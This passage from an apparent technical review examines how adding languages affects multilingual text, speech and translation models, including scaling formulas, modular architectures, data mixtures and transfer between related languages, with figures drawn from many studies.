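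Going from 7 to 15 languages raised scores, most of all in Swahili and Urdu, which the paper treats as low-resource. Beyond 15, scores fell in every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Widening each token's representation from 768 numbers to 960 let a 30-language model match the original 7-language one, but a 100-language model scored lower even with 1,152 numbers.

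Each of these models trained for the same number of steps, so the 100-language model had also read much less of each language. Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, separated the effect of adding languages from the effect of reading less of each one. They began with 13 languages and expanded to 30, 60 and 75. In one series, every model trained for 125,000 steps. In the other, they lengthened training to as many as 269,000 steps, so that every model saw the same number of examples in the original 13 languages. Scores fell in both series as languages were added. A shortage of examples can't explain the second decline, and neither can a change of vocabulary, because all the models used XLM-R's tokenizer. The likely cause is interference, in which training on one language disturbs what the network has learned about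 another.

Their remedy, X-Mod, gives each language its own small module in each of the network's 12 layers. Each language's modules have 7 million parameters in total, and all languages share another 270 million. Text passes only through its own language's modules, so the computation per token does not grow as languages are added. The table compares X-Mod with a model in which all languages share one set of modules. Both models were trained on text in 60 languages, but on task examples only in English.

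| Language | XNLI, shared | XNLI, X-Mod | Finding names, shared | Finding names, X-Mod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.8 | 84.4 | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| Arabic | 69.2 | 71.2 | 74.1 | 78.9 |
| Hindi | 66.6 | 68.3 | 64.4 | 70.1 |
| Swahili | 62.1 | 66.9 | 57.2 | 73.4 |

X-Mod's scores stayed the same or improved slightly as the number of languages grew. But its 60 module sets total 420 million parameters, which makes it more than twice as large as the shared model. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the benefit of private parameters from the benefit of having more parameters overall.

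It also mattered when the modules were added. When Pfeiffer and colleagues added them to a finished shared model, its scores stayed close to their earlier, reduced level. Parameters reserved for one language also need enough text in that language to train them. The 75-language version was less stable, which they attribute to 15 languages with very little text, whose modules were rarely updated during training. The Tamil embeddings in the 54-tokenizer study had a similar problem because they were also rarely trained.

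### How much text the other languages can replace

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) expressed a low-resource language's gain as an amount of text, a more practical measure than XNLI scores. They trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages and estimated how much text a single-language model would need to predict each target language as well as the multilingual model did. Each target language had its own fixed tokenizer, so adding other languages never shrank its vocabulary.

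In the low-resource setting, the target language had one million tokens of text. Adding 100 million tokens from ten similar languages helped the largest models as much, on average, as adding about 33% more text in the target language, or roughly 330,000 tokens. Adding the same amount from ten dissimilar languages was equivalent to 22% more. Adding a billion tokens did no better than adding 100 million, and was equivalent to only about 22% more even when the tokens came from similar languages.

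The benefit soon disappeared as the amount of text in the target language grew. With ten million tokens in the target language, adding a billion tokens from other languages made all but the largest models worse. With a billion tokens in the target language, the same addition hurt the largest models about as much as deleting 63% of the target-language text, and the smallest about as much as deleting 88%.

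Model size changed both outcomes. In the million-token setting, the best gain was 12% in the smallest models and 33% in the largest, which had about 45 million parameters. Chang and colleagues therefore attribute much of the harm to limited capacity. The 33% is the best average result for very small models, and the experiment does not show where the gain would stop in a model a hundred times larger.

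### A formula for languages, model size and text

Longpre and colleagues took the question to models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their study, *ATLAS*, comprises 774 training runs on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in more than 400 languages. In 120 of the runs, they varied the number of languages from 4 to 50 and gave every language an equal share of the training text. They summarised the results, together with those of single-language and two-language models, in one formula for the loss in a given language:

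$$L = L_\infty + \underbrace{A\,K^{\phi} / N^{\alpha}}_{\text{capacity term}} + \underbrace{B\,K^{\psi} / D_t^{\beta}}_{\text{text term}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D_t$ is the number of tokens the model is trained on in that language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last is the loss due to limited text.

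The exponent $\phi$ is 0.11. Because it is positive, adding languages makes the capacity problem worse, but only mildly. Four times as many languages raise the capacity term by about 16%, since $4^{0.11} \approx 1.16$. The exponent $\psi$ is -0.04. Because it is negative, transfer from the added languages partly makes up for missing text, and the same fourfold increase lowers the text term by about 5%.

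Whether a language gains overall depends on which term is larger for it. The next table shows this for two languages with invented starting values, leaving out $L_\infty$. The number of languages quadruples while the model's size and the tokens per language stay fixed.

| | Capacity term | Text term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language with little text, before | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| The same language, after | 0.116 | 0.378 | 0.495 |
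| Language with plenty of text, before | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| The same language, after | 0.233 | 0.189 | 0.422 |

The formula implies a turning point, although Longpre and colleagues do not state it. Adding languages lowers the loss only while the text term is more than 0.11/0.04, or 2.75, times the capacity term. Each added language raises the capacity term and lowers the text term, so even a language that benefits at first eventually reaches that ratio, and then its loss starts to rise. With a larger model, the turning point comes after more languages have been added.

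If the total number of tokens is fixed instead, each language gets fewer tokens as more languages are added, so the text term also rises. In the runs, the loss relative to a single-language model grew steadily with the number of languages. Larger models and longer training both reduced this penalty, and model size helped more.

The formula fits the runs well ($R^2$ of at least 0.87, where 1 is a perfect fit), but it provides little information about low-resource languages. The mixtures of up to 32 languages contain only languages with a good deal of text. Languages such as Yoruba, Ewe and Guaraní appear only in the 50-language mixture, so the experiment could not measure how performance on them changes as more languages are added.

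### Four times as many languages

A developer can use the formula to work out what it takes to add languages without making the existing ones worse. If the number of languages grows by a factor of $r$, the cheapest way to keep the loss constant is to scale the model and the total training text as follows:

$$\frac{N'}{N} = r^{\phi/\alpha} \qquad\qquad \frac{D'_{\text{tot}}}{D_{\text{tot}}} = r^{\,1+\psi/\beta}$$

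For four times as many languages, this gives 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens. Each language therefore gets 2.74/4, or about 68%, of the text it had before, for the same loss. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or 3.84. In general, compute grows as $r^{0.97}$, almost in proportion to the number of languages.

One alternative is to train four separate models, each the size of the original and each covering a quarter of the languages. Longpre and colleagues do not make this comparison, so what follows is inferred from their formula. The four models would take 4 times the original compute, compared with 3.84 times for the joint model, so sharing saves only about 4%. It saves much more storage, because the joint model has 1.4 times as many parameters as the original, while the four models together have 4 times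 as many. But each token passes through a model 40% larger, so every answer takes more compute.

For a low-resource language, the 32% saving matters more, because a developer can buy compute but often cannot find more text. The calculation assumes that every language has the same amount of text and that it does not matter which languages share a model. Four models built around related languages might do better than the formula predicts.

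### Four hundred languages with almost no loss

Languages rarely get equal shares of the training text in practice. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, a separate study from the one on parity-aware encoding, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of dividing the text that are more common. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400.

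In one series, each language's share matched its share of the available web text. The other series raised the shares of small languages with the kind of sampling formula developers use for tokenizers, so a language with a thousandth as much text as another got a share roughly an eighth as large. The table shows the loss in English (lower is better).

| Number of other languages | Natural shares | Raised shares for small languages |
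|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Losses in the other languages also stayed stable with natural shares, but they rose by up to about 0.1 with raised shares, partly because text in the smaller languages replaced some of the text in the larger ones. The increase was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of text in the earlier languages constant at each expansion. They attribute the remaining increase to the poor quality of web text in very small languages, which appears more often in training when shares are raised.

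They conclude that the number of languages does little harm in itself. That is fair for the languages already in the mixture, but the natural-share result is less impressive than the figure of 400 languages suggests. The languages were added in order of size, so the last 200 contributed very little text. So little text could hardly have affected the other languages, and it gave the model little chance to learn the new ones. The small size of these additions also explains most of the apparent conflict with *ATLAS*, where every new language took an equal share from the rest.

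Foroutan and colleagues also found that adding English barely changed the loss in other languages. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters, keeping the text in 29 other languages at 90 billion tokens while increasing English until it made up 60% of the total.

### Which languages help

The formula for the number of languages treats them all alike. A second formula in *ATLAS* gives them different weights. It replaces the amount of text in the target language with an effective amount:

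$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_{i} \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

The first term is the target language's own text. The sum covers three other languages prominent in the mixture, each with its own weight $\tau_i$, and the last term covers everything else. If a weight is 0.1, ten tokens in that language count as one in the target language. The function $S$ discounts repeated text, so each further pass adds less than the one before.

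The formula predicted results for mixtures left out of the fitting better when it gave the other languages separate weights instead of one shared weight, with $R^2$ rising from 0.66 to 0.82. It therefore matters which languages a developer adds, as well as how many.

To guide that choice, Longpre and colleagues produced a table of transfer scores for 38 languages (1,444 combinations), using models with 2 billion parameters. Among the 30 languages in the main version of the table, English was one of the five most helpful partners for 19, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with all the others.

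Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred of these scores by training two-language models. They estimated the rest from the results of training a multilingual model further on a single language. The estimates matched the measured scores fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.85), but the ten languages with measured scores all have plenty of text, so the scores for low-resource languages are extrapolations. Developers should test them before relying on them.

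Average scores were negative even between languages that share a script. These scores were measured after the model had trained on 42 billion tokens in the target language, when it had little left to gain from another language. Scores were higher earlier in training, which is closer to the case of a low-resource language. They also improved with model size, moving towards zero for poorly matched pairs such as English and Chinese. Some of the apparent incompatibility between languages is therefore due to limited model capacity.

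The two largest studies disagree about why some languages help more. Longpre and colleagues take the advantage of a common script as a sign that shared tokens are a main route of transfer. Chang and colleagues measured vocabulary overlap directly, along with grammatical similarity and geographical distance. Grammatical similarity accounted for 24.2% of the variation in performance on the small languages, and adding vocabulary overlap and geographical distance raised this only to 26.4%. This favours the view that transfer happens through shared layers, but grammatical similarity may be a proxy for common ancestry. Also, neither study changed the vocabulary overlap while keeping the languages the same, as the renumbering experiments did.

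Foroutan and colleagues found that relatedness between languages matters most when text is scarce. They trained models on groups of mostly Slavic or Cyrillic-script languages, with English, Russian or both as the dominant language. English and Russian were about equally useful when the dominant language made up no more than half the text. Russian was slightly better when the dominant language made up 60% or more and the others had little text. A mixture of English and Russian gave the lowest loss.

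### The vocabulary's part in the curse

The widened 100-language model still performed worse than the seven-language model, which Conneau and colleagues attributed to its vocabulary having stayed at 150,000 entries. If languages shared no entries, each would have about 21,000 in the seven-language model and 1,500 in the 100-language model.

Conneau and colleagues gave 100-language models vocabularies of different sizes. Going from 32,000 entries to 256,000 raised XNLI accuracy by 2.8 points, even though they narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters constant. At that size, parameters helped more in the embeddings than in the inner layers. With the inner layers unchanged, going from 128,000 entries to 512,000 added more than 3 points, but it also made the model larger. They chose 250,000 entries for XLM-R because a larger vocabulary made the model too slow.

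Longpre and colleagues isolated the effect of the vocabulary in another way. They trained models on a single language, using either a 64,000-entry vocabulary built for that language or one of the same size built for many. Because no other language took up model capacity, any difference came from the vocabulary. Models with the multilingual vocabulary needed more compute to reach the same loss. Training on the full multilingual mixture increased the compute needed further. English was affected most, which Longpre and colleagues take as a sign that it gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

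The curse has causes besides vocabulary, though. In the X-Mod experiments, the original languages kept their tokens, but performance on them still fell. The same happened with the larger languages in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. Giving small languages more vocabulary entries can also hurt performance when there is too little text to train those entries.

### Starting from a multilingual model

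To build a model for one language, a developer can train it from scratch or continue training an existing multilingual model on that language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for eight languages, using 2-billion-parameter models. Continuing from the multilingual model gave better results at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

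The compute needed to reach the crossover grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.65, so doubling the model's size roughly triples the compute. Longpre and colleagues ignored repetition of text in this estimate. They also started from one multilingual model, and a better or worse one would move the crossover.

For low-resource languages, a multilingual model is still the clear choice. MADLAD-400 contains about 770 million tokens of Swahili, so training on 144 billion tokens would mean repeating all of it 187 times. Even Hindi, with 7.9 billion tokens, would need 18 passes. The curves for both languages already show diminishing returns from repetition. A multilingual model may be worse in Swahili than an ideal Swahili model, but there isn't enough Swahili text to train one.

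### Adding languages during fine-tuning

The competition is milder when a model already knows the languages and only has to learn a task. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of up to ten languages. The tasks were school mathematics and API calling, in which the model turns a user's request into a correctly formatted command for another program. Each language had the same number of examples, all translations of the same material. Fine-tuning each model on 22 mixtures for each task took 220 runs.

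As languages were added, accuracy generally kept rising in Bengali and Swahili, which the study classifies as low-resource, but levelled off in English, Spanish and Japanese. Scores clearly declined only for the smallest model on API calling, where they peaked at four training languages for the high-resource group and five for the low-resource group. The same model showed no such decline in mathematics, so the number of languages a model can handle depends on the task as well as the model's size.

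In a statistical model of all the results, going from one training language to ten was associated with about 3.6 points more accuracy, and including the test language was associated with another 8.9 points. For languages with plenty of text, training on a variety of other languages could replace task examples in the test language. In Spanish and Japanese, models fine-tuned on six or nine other languages did at least as well, within statistical error, as models fine-tuned on English plus the test language. In the low-resource languages, this held in only 62.5% of cases, even with nine training languages.

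These results are weak evidence about how many languages a model can learn from scratch, because the models had already been trained on text in many languages and ten is a small number. Mixtures with more languages also contained more examples in total, so some of the gain may come from training on the same problems in several wordings. Still, Dhaliwal and colleagues make a good case that a developer who already has a trained model should translate the training examples into several languages, especially the low-resource target language.

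### Room for 7,000 languages

*There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proved that a model's internal representations need not run out of room as languages are added. A representation is a list of numbers, and its length is the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions needed for $L$ languages grows only in proportion to $\log L$, so each doubling of the number of languages adds the same number of dimensions.

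The proof sets three conditions. Within each language, similarities between concepts must have the same order as in a good reference space, so that "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in every language. A word must be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept. Any two representations must be at least some fixed distance apart, which rules out the trivial solution of storing all translations of a word at a single point.

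Bafna and colleagues meet these conditions by joining two lists, one for the concept and one for the language. In the simplest version, both parts have equal weight, so the similarity of two words is the average of their concept and language similarities. Suppose "dog" and "cat" have a concept similarity of 0.8, the highest for any two concepts, and English and Swahili have a language similarity of 0.9. "Dog" and its Swahili translation "mbwa" then score (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95. "Dog" and "cat" score (0.8 + 1)/2, or 0.90, so the translation is closer, as required.

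The number of language lists that can be fairly similar but still distinct grows exponentially with the length of the lists, so the required length grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Conneau and colleagues added 384 dimensions for their 100-language model, and it still fell short.

The result shows that a suitable arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes that all languages express the same concepts with the same relations between them. The theorem covers only the number of dimensions, not the parameters a model needs for each language's words and grammar, so it is compatible with the capacity limits in *ATLAS*.

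Bafna and colleagues also trained small four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. These differed in whether total training text grew with the number of languages, whether languages had equal or realistic shares of it, and whether the test covered all languages or a fixed ten. As languages were added, quality fell on every measure in four of the eight set-ups. The other four were generally those in which the tested languages kept a large amount of text. In one of these, the ten largest languages kept all their text as others were added, and scores on those ten stayed roughly level. Low-resource languages rarely have that much text.

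## What speech recognition and translation show

A speech recogniser takes in sound, so it needs a vocabulary only for its output. The developer chooses whether that vocabulary contains the letters of every script, Latin letters alone, or symbols for speech sounds. A translation model reads and writes text, so it needs tokens for both languages. Speech recognisers therefore show how transfer works without shared input tokens, and some translation models show what happens when developers build the vocabulary separately from the rest of the model.

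Most of the speech results below are character error rates, where lower is better. The character error rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters as a percentage of the characters in the correct transcript.

### Fewer than 30 letters for 1,078 languages

In *Scaling A Simple Approach to Zero-Shot Speech Recognition*, Zhao, Pratap and Auli (2024) built a recogniser that writes every language in Latin letters. They romanised the transcripts of about 40,000 hours of speech in 1,078 languages, which reduced the set of output characters to fewer than 30, and fine-tuned an existing speech model on this data. To transcribe a new language, the system needs a list of that language's words in their normal spelling. It romanises the list and looks for the sequence of listed words that best fits the recogniser's Latin-letter output.

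This is zero-shot transfer in the sense that the model has had no transcribed speech in the language, but it needs some text. The table shows average error rates for 107 such languages. ASR-2K, the earlier system, predicts speech sounds and converts them into words.

| System | Training languages | With a word list | With word frequencies too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR-2K | 8 | 52.2 | 44.8 |
| Romanised | 8 | 40.7 | 38.5 |
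| Romanised | 1,078 | 29.2 | 25.2 |

Zhao and colleagues report a total relative reduction of 46%, although these averages give 44%. The middle row separates the effect of changing the method from that of adding languages. With only a word list, each lowered the error by 11.5 points. With word frequencies, changing the method lowered it by 6.3 points and adding languages by 13.3.

Adding languages also meant adding recordings, and for most of the new languages these were readings of the New Testament. The same was true for 90 of the 107 test languages. In the final test, adding languages cut the error rate on New Testament recordings from 33.5% to 12.6%, but on FLEURS, a benchmark without religious texts, only from 46.8% to 38.2%. The gain on FLEURS is probably closer to what a user would see.

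The word list is a more serious limitation. In the main test, the words came from the same collections as the recordings. When Zhao and colleagues instead took them from PanLex, a dictionary database that covers thousands of languages but often has fewer than 200 words for a given language, the error rate on New Testament recordings rose from 19.3% to 52.3%.

The study also tested Latin letters against phonetic notation, using separate recognisers for eight languages. With word frequencies, the error was 4.6% for Latin letters and 10.3% for phonetic notation from a general-purpose converter. With converters made for each language, phonetic notation had the lowest error, at 2.0%. This supports Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that conversion errors held back their phonetic text models. Few low-resource languages have a good converter, so romanisation may still be the better choice for them.

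### A few recordings as a guide to spelling

Meta's later system covers more than 1,600 languages and keeps their own scripts. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) built its output list of 9,812 characters by collecting every character in their transcripts and removing punctuation and very rare symbols. They call a language low-resource if it has less than ten hours of transcribed speech.

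One version of the system can transcribe a language for which it had no transcribed speech in training. The user supplies a few recordings in that language with their transcripts, followed by the recording to transcribe. The model's training examples have the same form, which trains it to use the first recordings as a guide. This is few-shot transfer with examples in the prompt, although Keren and colleagues call it zero-shot. They tested it on 32 languages left out of the transcribed training data. The other columns show error rates on four collections in languages the model was trained on.

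| Examples given | Left-out languages | MMS-lab | Omnilingual corpus | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 2.9 | 20.3 | 7.6 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 3.7 | 21.9 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 4.3 | 23.2 | 8.3 | 10.3 |

A simpler recogniser that needs no examples had an error rate of 26.3% on the left-out languages, so ten examples cut the best previous error rate by almost half. But on MMS-lab, the collection with the most languages, ten examples raised the error rate by about the same proportion. Users can avoid this increase with the separate models Meta released for the languages in the training data.

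The examples seem to help mostly with spelling. With German left out of training, the simple recogniser turned "was kommt als nächstes" (what comes next) into "vas comt als nekstes", which is a fair record of the sounds. It had transferred what it had learned about sounds from other languages but lacked German spelling conventions. With examples, the model wrote "was komt als nächstes".

The model had probably been trained on speech in many of the 32 "unseen" languages, because its encoder, the part that processes sound, was first trained on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech in more than 1,600 languages. Zhao and colleagues used an older encoder to avoid this. Half of the 32 languages also have plenty of speech available.

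The shared output list also means that a recogniser sometimes writes a correct word in the wrong script, because the audio doesn't indicate which script to use. Nearly every character then counts as an error. This explains why examples helped on Common Voice even in familiar languages. In a separate experiment, Keren and colleagues got a similar benefit by specifying the language and script for the model, which lowered the Common Voice error from 11.3% to 7.9%. A text model rarely has this problem, because its input already shows the script.

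Their results also clearly show the curse of multilinguality. For 11 languages with five to ten hours of speech, the 300-million-parameter recogniser had an average error of 20.0%. Fine-tuning a copy on each language cut this to 10.3%, lower than the 11.7% of the seven-billion-parameter model that serves all languages. But the copies depended on what the shared model had learned, since copies that started from the speech encoder alone, before any training on transcripts, still had an average error of 12.6% after six times as many training steps.

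### One language's sound rules applied to another

Every language restricts how sounds may combine. English, for example, allows "brick" but not "bnick". Linguists call these rules phonotactics. A recogniser that has learned one language's phonotactics can use them to correct mistakes in identifying sounds, but in a new language the same rules may introduce mistakes.

In *How Phonotactics Affect Multilingual and Zero-Shot ASR Performance*, Feng, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested this with a two-part recogniser. One part estimates which sounds a recording contains, and the other scores how likely a sequence of sounds is. Most newer recognisers learn both together, but keeping them separate let the researchers replace one without changing the other. They left out each of 13 languages in turn and trained on the other 12.

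The next table shows the percentage of sounds the system got wrong across all languages. In each row, the sound rules come from the same languages as the recordings. The weaker rules cover sequences of three sounds, while the stronger ones allow only known words in likely three-word sequences.

| Training languages | Three-sound rules | Word rules |
|---|---|---|
| Only the language tested | 37.7 | 30.0 |
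| All 13 | 43.0 | 34.2 |
| Only the other 12 | 82.6 | 85.1 |

Stronger rules helped when they included the tested language's rules and hurt otherwise. This is a clear example of over-specialisation without a tokenizer.

Compared with a system that used only how common each sound is, three-sound rules from the other 12 languages lowered the error in the eight languages with noisy, natural recordings and raised it in the five with cleaner ones. Perhaps a rough guess about likely sequences helps when the audio is unclear, though differences between the languages could also explain the result.

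Replacing the foreign rules with the tested language's own shows how much of the error came from the rules. In Spanish, this reduced the error from 64.6% to 33.9%, and training on Spanish recordings as well reduced it to 10.3%. In Czech, the error fell from 70.5% to 55.2% and then to 14.1%. The foreign rules therefore caused more of the error than unfamiliar sounds did in Spanish, but unfamiliar sounds caused more of it in Czech and most of the other languages.

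Overlap in these sounds is something like vocabulary overlap. When Feng and colleagues sorted the sounds by how many of the 13 languages use them, sounds found in four languages or fewer had error rates near 100%. Only those shared by at least 11 languages transferred reasonably well. Widely shared sounds also occur more often in training, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to sharing itself.

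The system treated the same vowel in two different tones as two unrelated symbols, so Vietnamese had 204 vowels and the whole system had more than 800 sounds. With these units, training on all 13 languages gave worse results than training on one. Multilingual training did help in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which split sounds into about 100 smaller symbols and marked tone separately. The two systems differed in other ways too, but the larger units seem to have reduced sharing between languages, as longer tokens can in text.

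A newer benchmark suggests that recognisers still rely on learned sequences. In *Realization in Speech Models*, Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the sounds in English recordings with silence and checked whether models transcribed only what was left. Two families of models increasingly wrote down sounds that were not there. One of them, POWSM, still had the lowest average error on unfamiliar languages, 18.7%, compared with 21.9% for a version that depends less on its own earlier output. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that learned patterns can help in a new language, but the difference comes mostly from one language, Tusom, where it was ten points. On a collection of 95 languages, the less dependent version had the lower error, 15.3% compared with 17.1%.

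### The first related language helps most

Some speech systems need no written output. An acoustic word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a spoken word, and a good model gives similar lists to two recordings of the same word, even from different speakers. People can use such a model to search recordings in a language that has no transcripts. Researchers train it on word pairs from languages with transcripts, then apply it directly to a language without them. They score it by average precision, which measures how well it separates pairs of the same word from pairs of different words, with 100% being perfect.

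In *Improved acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages using multilingual transfer*, Kamper, Matusevych and Goldwater (2020) trained models on Russian, then added Czech, then French, and finally three more languages. For their main model, scores in Spanish, Turkish and Mandarin kept rising as they added languages, while scores in Hausa, Croatian and Swedish levelled off after two training languages. Training on Russian alone was nearly always more useful than training on untranscribed speech in the target language.

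Jacobs and Kamper (2021) found that multilingual transfer of acoustic word embeddings improves when the training languages are related to the target. They worked with South African languages and used the same number of word pairs from each training language. For Zulu, they trained each model on three languages. The score was 37.5% with no close relative among the three, 55.7% with one, 60.9% with two and 68.6% with three. For Sotho, they trained each model on two languages, and the score was about 52% with no close relative, 64.8% with one and 76.7% with two.

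The first related language clearly helped most in Zulu, but in Sotho the second helped almost as much as the first. Using related languages also made up for a lack of data. Zulu reached 58.6% with three related languages and a tenth of the usual word pairs, which was higher than its result with one related language and two others, all with the full number of word pairs.

Once the training set included languages related to the target language, adding unrelated ones neither helped nor hurt much. Results for Tsonga, which had no close relative in the set, improved gradually with each added language. Training on a variety of languages may be the only help available for a language like Tsonga.

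Kamper and colleagues also found over-specialisation that depends on the training objective. One of their models learns to push recordings of different words apart, while another learns to reconstruct one recording of a word from a second recording of it. The first model did better in five of the six training languages (76.7% to 62.6% in Czech, for example) but worse in all six new languages. Good results in the training languages are therefore a poor guide to which model will transfer best.

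### An advantage that fades with more recordings

A developer with some transcribed speech in a new language can fine-tune an existing recogniser on it. Banfic (2026), in *Data Scale, Not Latency, Shapes Cross-Lingual Encoder Transfer in Streaming ASR*, compared two starting points for streaming recognition, which transcribes speech while the speaker is still talking. One was an English encoder, and the other was the same encoder after further training on about 9,000 hours of German, Spanish, French, Dutch and Italian. Both used the same multilingual tokenizer, so the comparison tests the effect of shared layers, not vocabulary.

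The table shows how many percentage points lower the word error rate was when training started from the multilingual model. This rate is like the character error rate but counts whole words. The "seen" languages are German, Spanish, French and Dutch. The "unseen" languages, which had little or no part in the multilingual training, are Portuguese, Croatian, Polish and Icelandic.

| Hours of target speech | Seen languages | Unseen languages |
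|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

At 1,000 hours, the advantage in the unseen group was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over all eight languages, a simple formula describes the decline:

$$\text{advantage} \approx 4 \left(\frac{\text{hours}}{100}\right)^{-0.92}$$

Each doubling of the target-language speech thus roughly halves the advantage, from 4 points at 100 hours to about 2 at 200.

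The experiment does not test low-resource conditions, since its minimum of 100 hours is ten times the limit that Keren and colleagues use. The formula should not be extended down to ten hours, where it would give an implausible advantage of 33 points. The average gain for unseen languages also depends heavily on Portuguese, which gained 4.5 points and has three close relatives in the multilingual training. The other three unseen languages gained between 1.5 and 1.9 points.

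Fine-tuning on one related language first did not help with Croatian. Banfic fine-tuned the multilingual model on 1,000 hours of Polish and then on Croatian, and its error rate on FLEURS was 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than when it was fine-tuned directly on Croatian. This differs from the Zulu result, but the two studies tested different things. Jacobs and Kamper trained on relatives and other languages together, whereas Banfic trained on Polish alone just before Croatian, which may have fitted the model too closely to Polish.

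Banfic also tested a hybrid encoder, with the lower 12 layers taken from the English encoder and the upper 12 from the multilingual one. It did as well as the full multilingual encoder, so the benefit of multilingual training evidently lies in the upper layers, which are further from the raw sound.

### Translating from a language the translator has never read

In translation, a new language brings back the problem of input tokens. Mullov, Pham and Waibel (2024), in *Decoupled Vocabulary Learning Enables Zero-Shot Translation from Unseen Languages*, dealt with it by learning the vocabulary separately:

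1. Take embeddings for whole words, learned from ordinary text in each language.
2. Use bilingual dictionaries to rotate these embeddings into one common space, so that translations lie close together.
3. Freeze them and train the translator's other layers on translated sentences in a few languages.
4. For a new language, align its word embeddings in the same way and plug them in, with no further training.

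The languages share no tokens, so a word that occurs in both Spanish and Portuguese gets two entries, connected only by the similarity of their embeddings.

Mullov and colleagues trained their main model on translated TED talks in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. They compared it with a similar translator that uses a shared byte-pair vocabulary, first without any training in the new language and then after adapting its vocabulary and parameters to that language. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation into English. chrF++ measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one in short sequences of characters and words, so higher scores are better.

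| From | Shared vocabulary, no adaptation | Separate vocabularies, no adaptation | Shared vocabulary, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 34.9 | 61.2 | 62.4 |
| Bulgarian | 11.4 | 49.9 | 59.2 |
| Russian | 11.0 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| Turkish | 16.1 | 32.5 | 48.2 |
| Korean | 11.1 | 25.1 | 41.7 |

The paper's text gives the Portuguese score as 61.0. Either way, a model trained on no Portuguese sentences scored within about 1.5 points of one adapted to the language. In Korean the gap was 17 points, and the translations were barely intelligible.

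The first column shows the effect of shared tokens alone. Portuguese, which has many strings in common with Spanish, scored far higher than Russian or Korean, but its translations were still unintelligible. Linking words with a dictionary gave much better results than linking them by spelling. This fits the idea that shared tokens serve as anchors that align the embeddings, so a model can do without them if something else aligns the embeddings.

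Adding languages helped mainly when they were related to the new one, though distant languages sometimes helped too. In a faster but weaker version of the model, training only on Spanish to English gave Portuguese a score of 54.7. The score rose to 58.1 with five languages, then fell to 55.2 with ten, which included Russian, Polish and Chinese. Bulgarian rose from 45.7 to 50.5 when Mullov and colleagues added three Slavic languages, then slipped to 49.4 when they added Vietnamese and Chinese. Turkish and Arabic, which have no relatives in any of the sets, also gained a little from the Slavic languages.

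Related source languages might help each other in ways other than having similar vocabularies. Many TED talks exist in several languages, so a translation model may learn to produce the same English sentence from each. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) therefore measures the vocabulary overlap of two source languages separately from the share of their training sentences that have the same English translation. Mullov and colleagues did not separate these effects.

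Translating into a new language is harder, because the model must produce its words in the right order and form. Mullov and colleagues used back-translation, in which the model translates ordinary sentences in the new language into languages it was already trained on, however roughly, and then trains in the opposite direction on those pairs. After several rounds with 182,000 Turkish sentences, translation from English into Turkish scored 40.4, compared with 42.2 for a model trained on real translations.

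The method would be hard to use for a low-resource language. Its word embeddings came from large amounts of web text, which every language in the table has. The method uses ordinary text and a dictionary instead of translated sentences, which makes the data easier to collect, but this doesn't help a language that has neither.

### What carries over to text models

The results on related languages apply best to text models, since Chang and colleagues found the same pattern there. The speech results show that this pattern can arise without written tokens. They do not prove that shared layers fully explain it, because related languages have words that sound alike, and a model can use similar sounds much as it uses similar spellings.

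Artetxe and colleagues had already shown a similar result in text models, where new embeddings can make an English network work in another language. Mullov and colleagues went further, with a network that needed no training on the new language at all. However, they showed this only for translation, using whole-word vocabularies that would be awkward in a large language model.

The success of the 30-letter recogniser is much weaker evidence about text. A recogniser has to identify sounds and spell them, and a word list can resolve much of the ambiguity afterwards. A text model that read single Latin letters would have to build every word's meaning from them, over much longer sequences. The gains from romanising text were in models with vocabularies of 100,000 entries.

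The phonotactics experiment is harder to apply to models that write text. A speech recogniser can check its predictions against the recording, and its designers can give those predictions less weight when the language is new. A text model has no recording and relies mostly on its knowledge of likely sequences, so removing what it learned from other languages would also remove much of the transfer.
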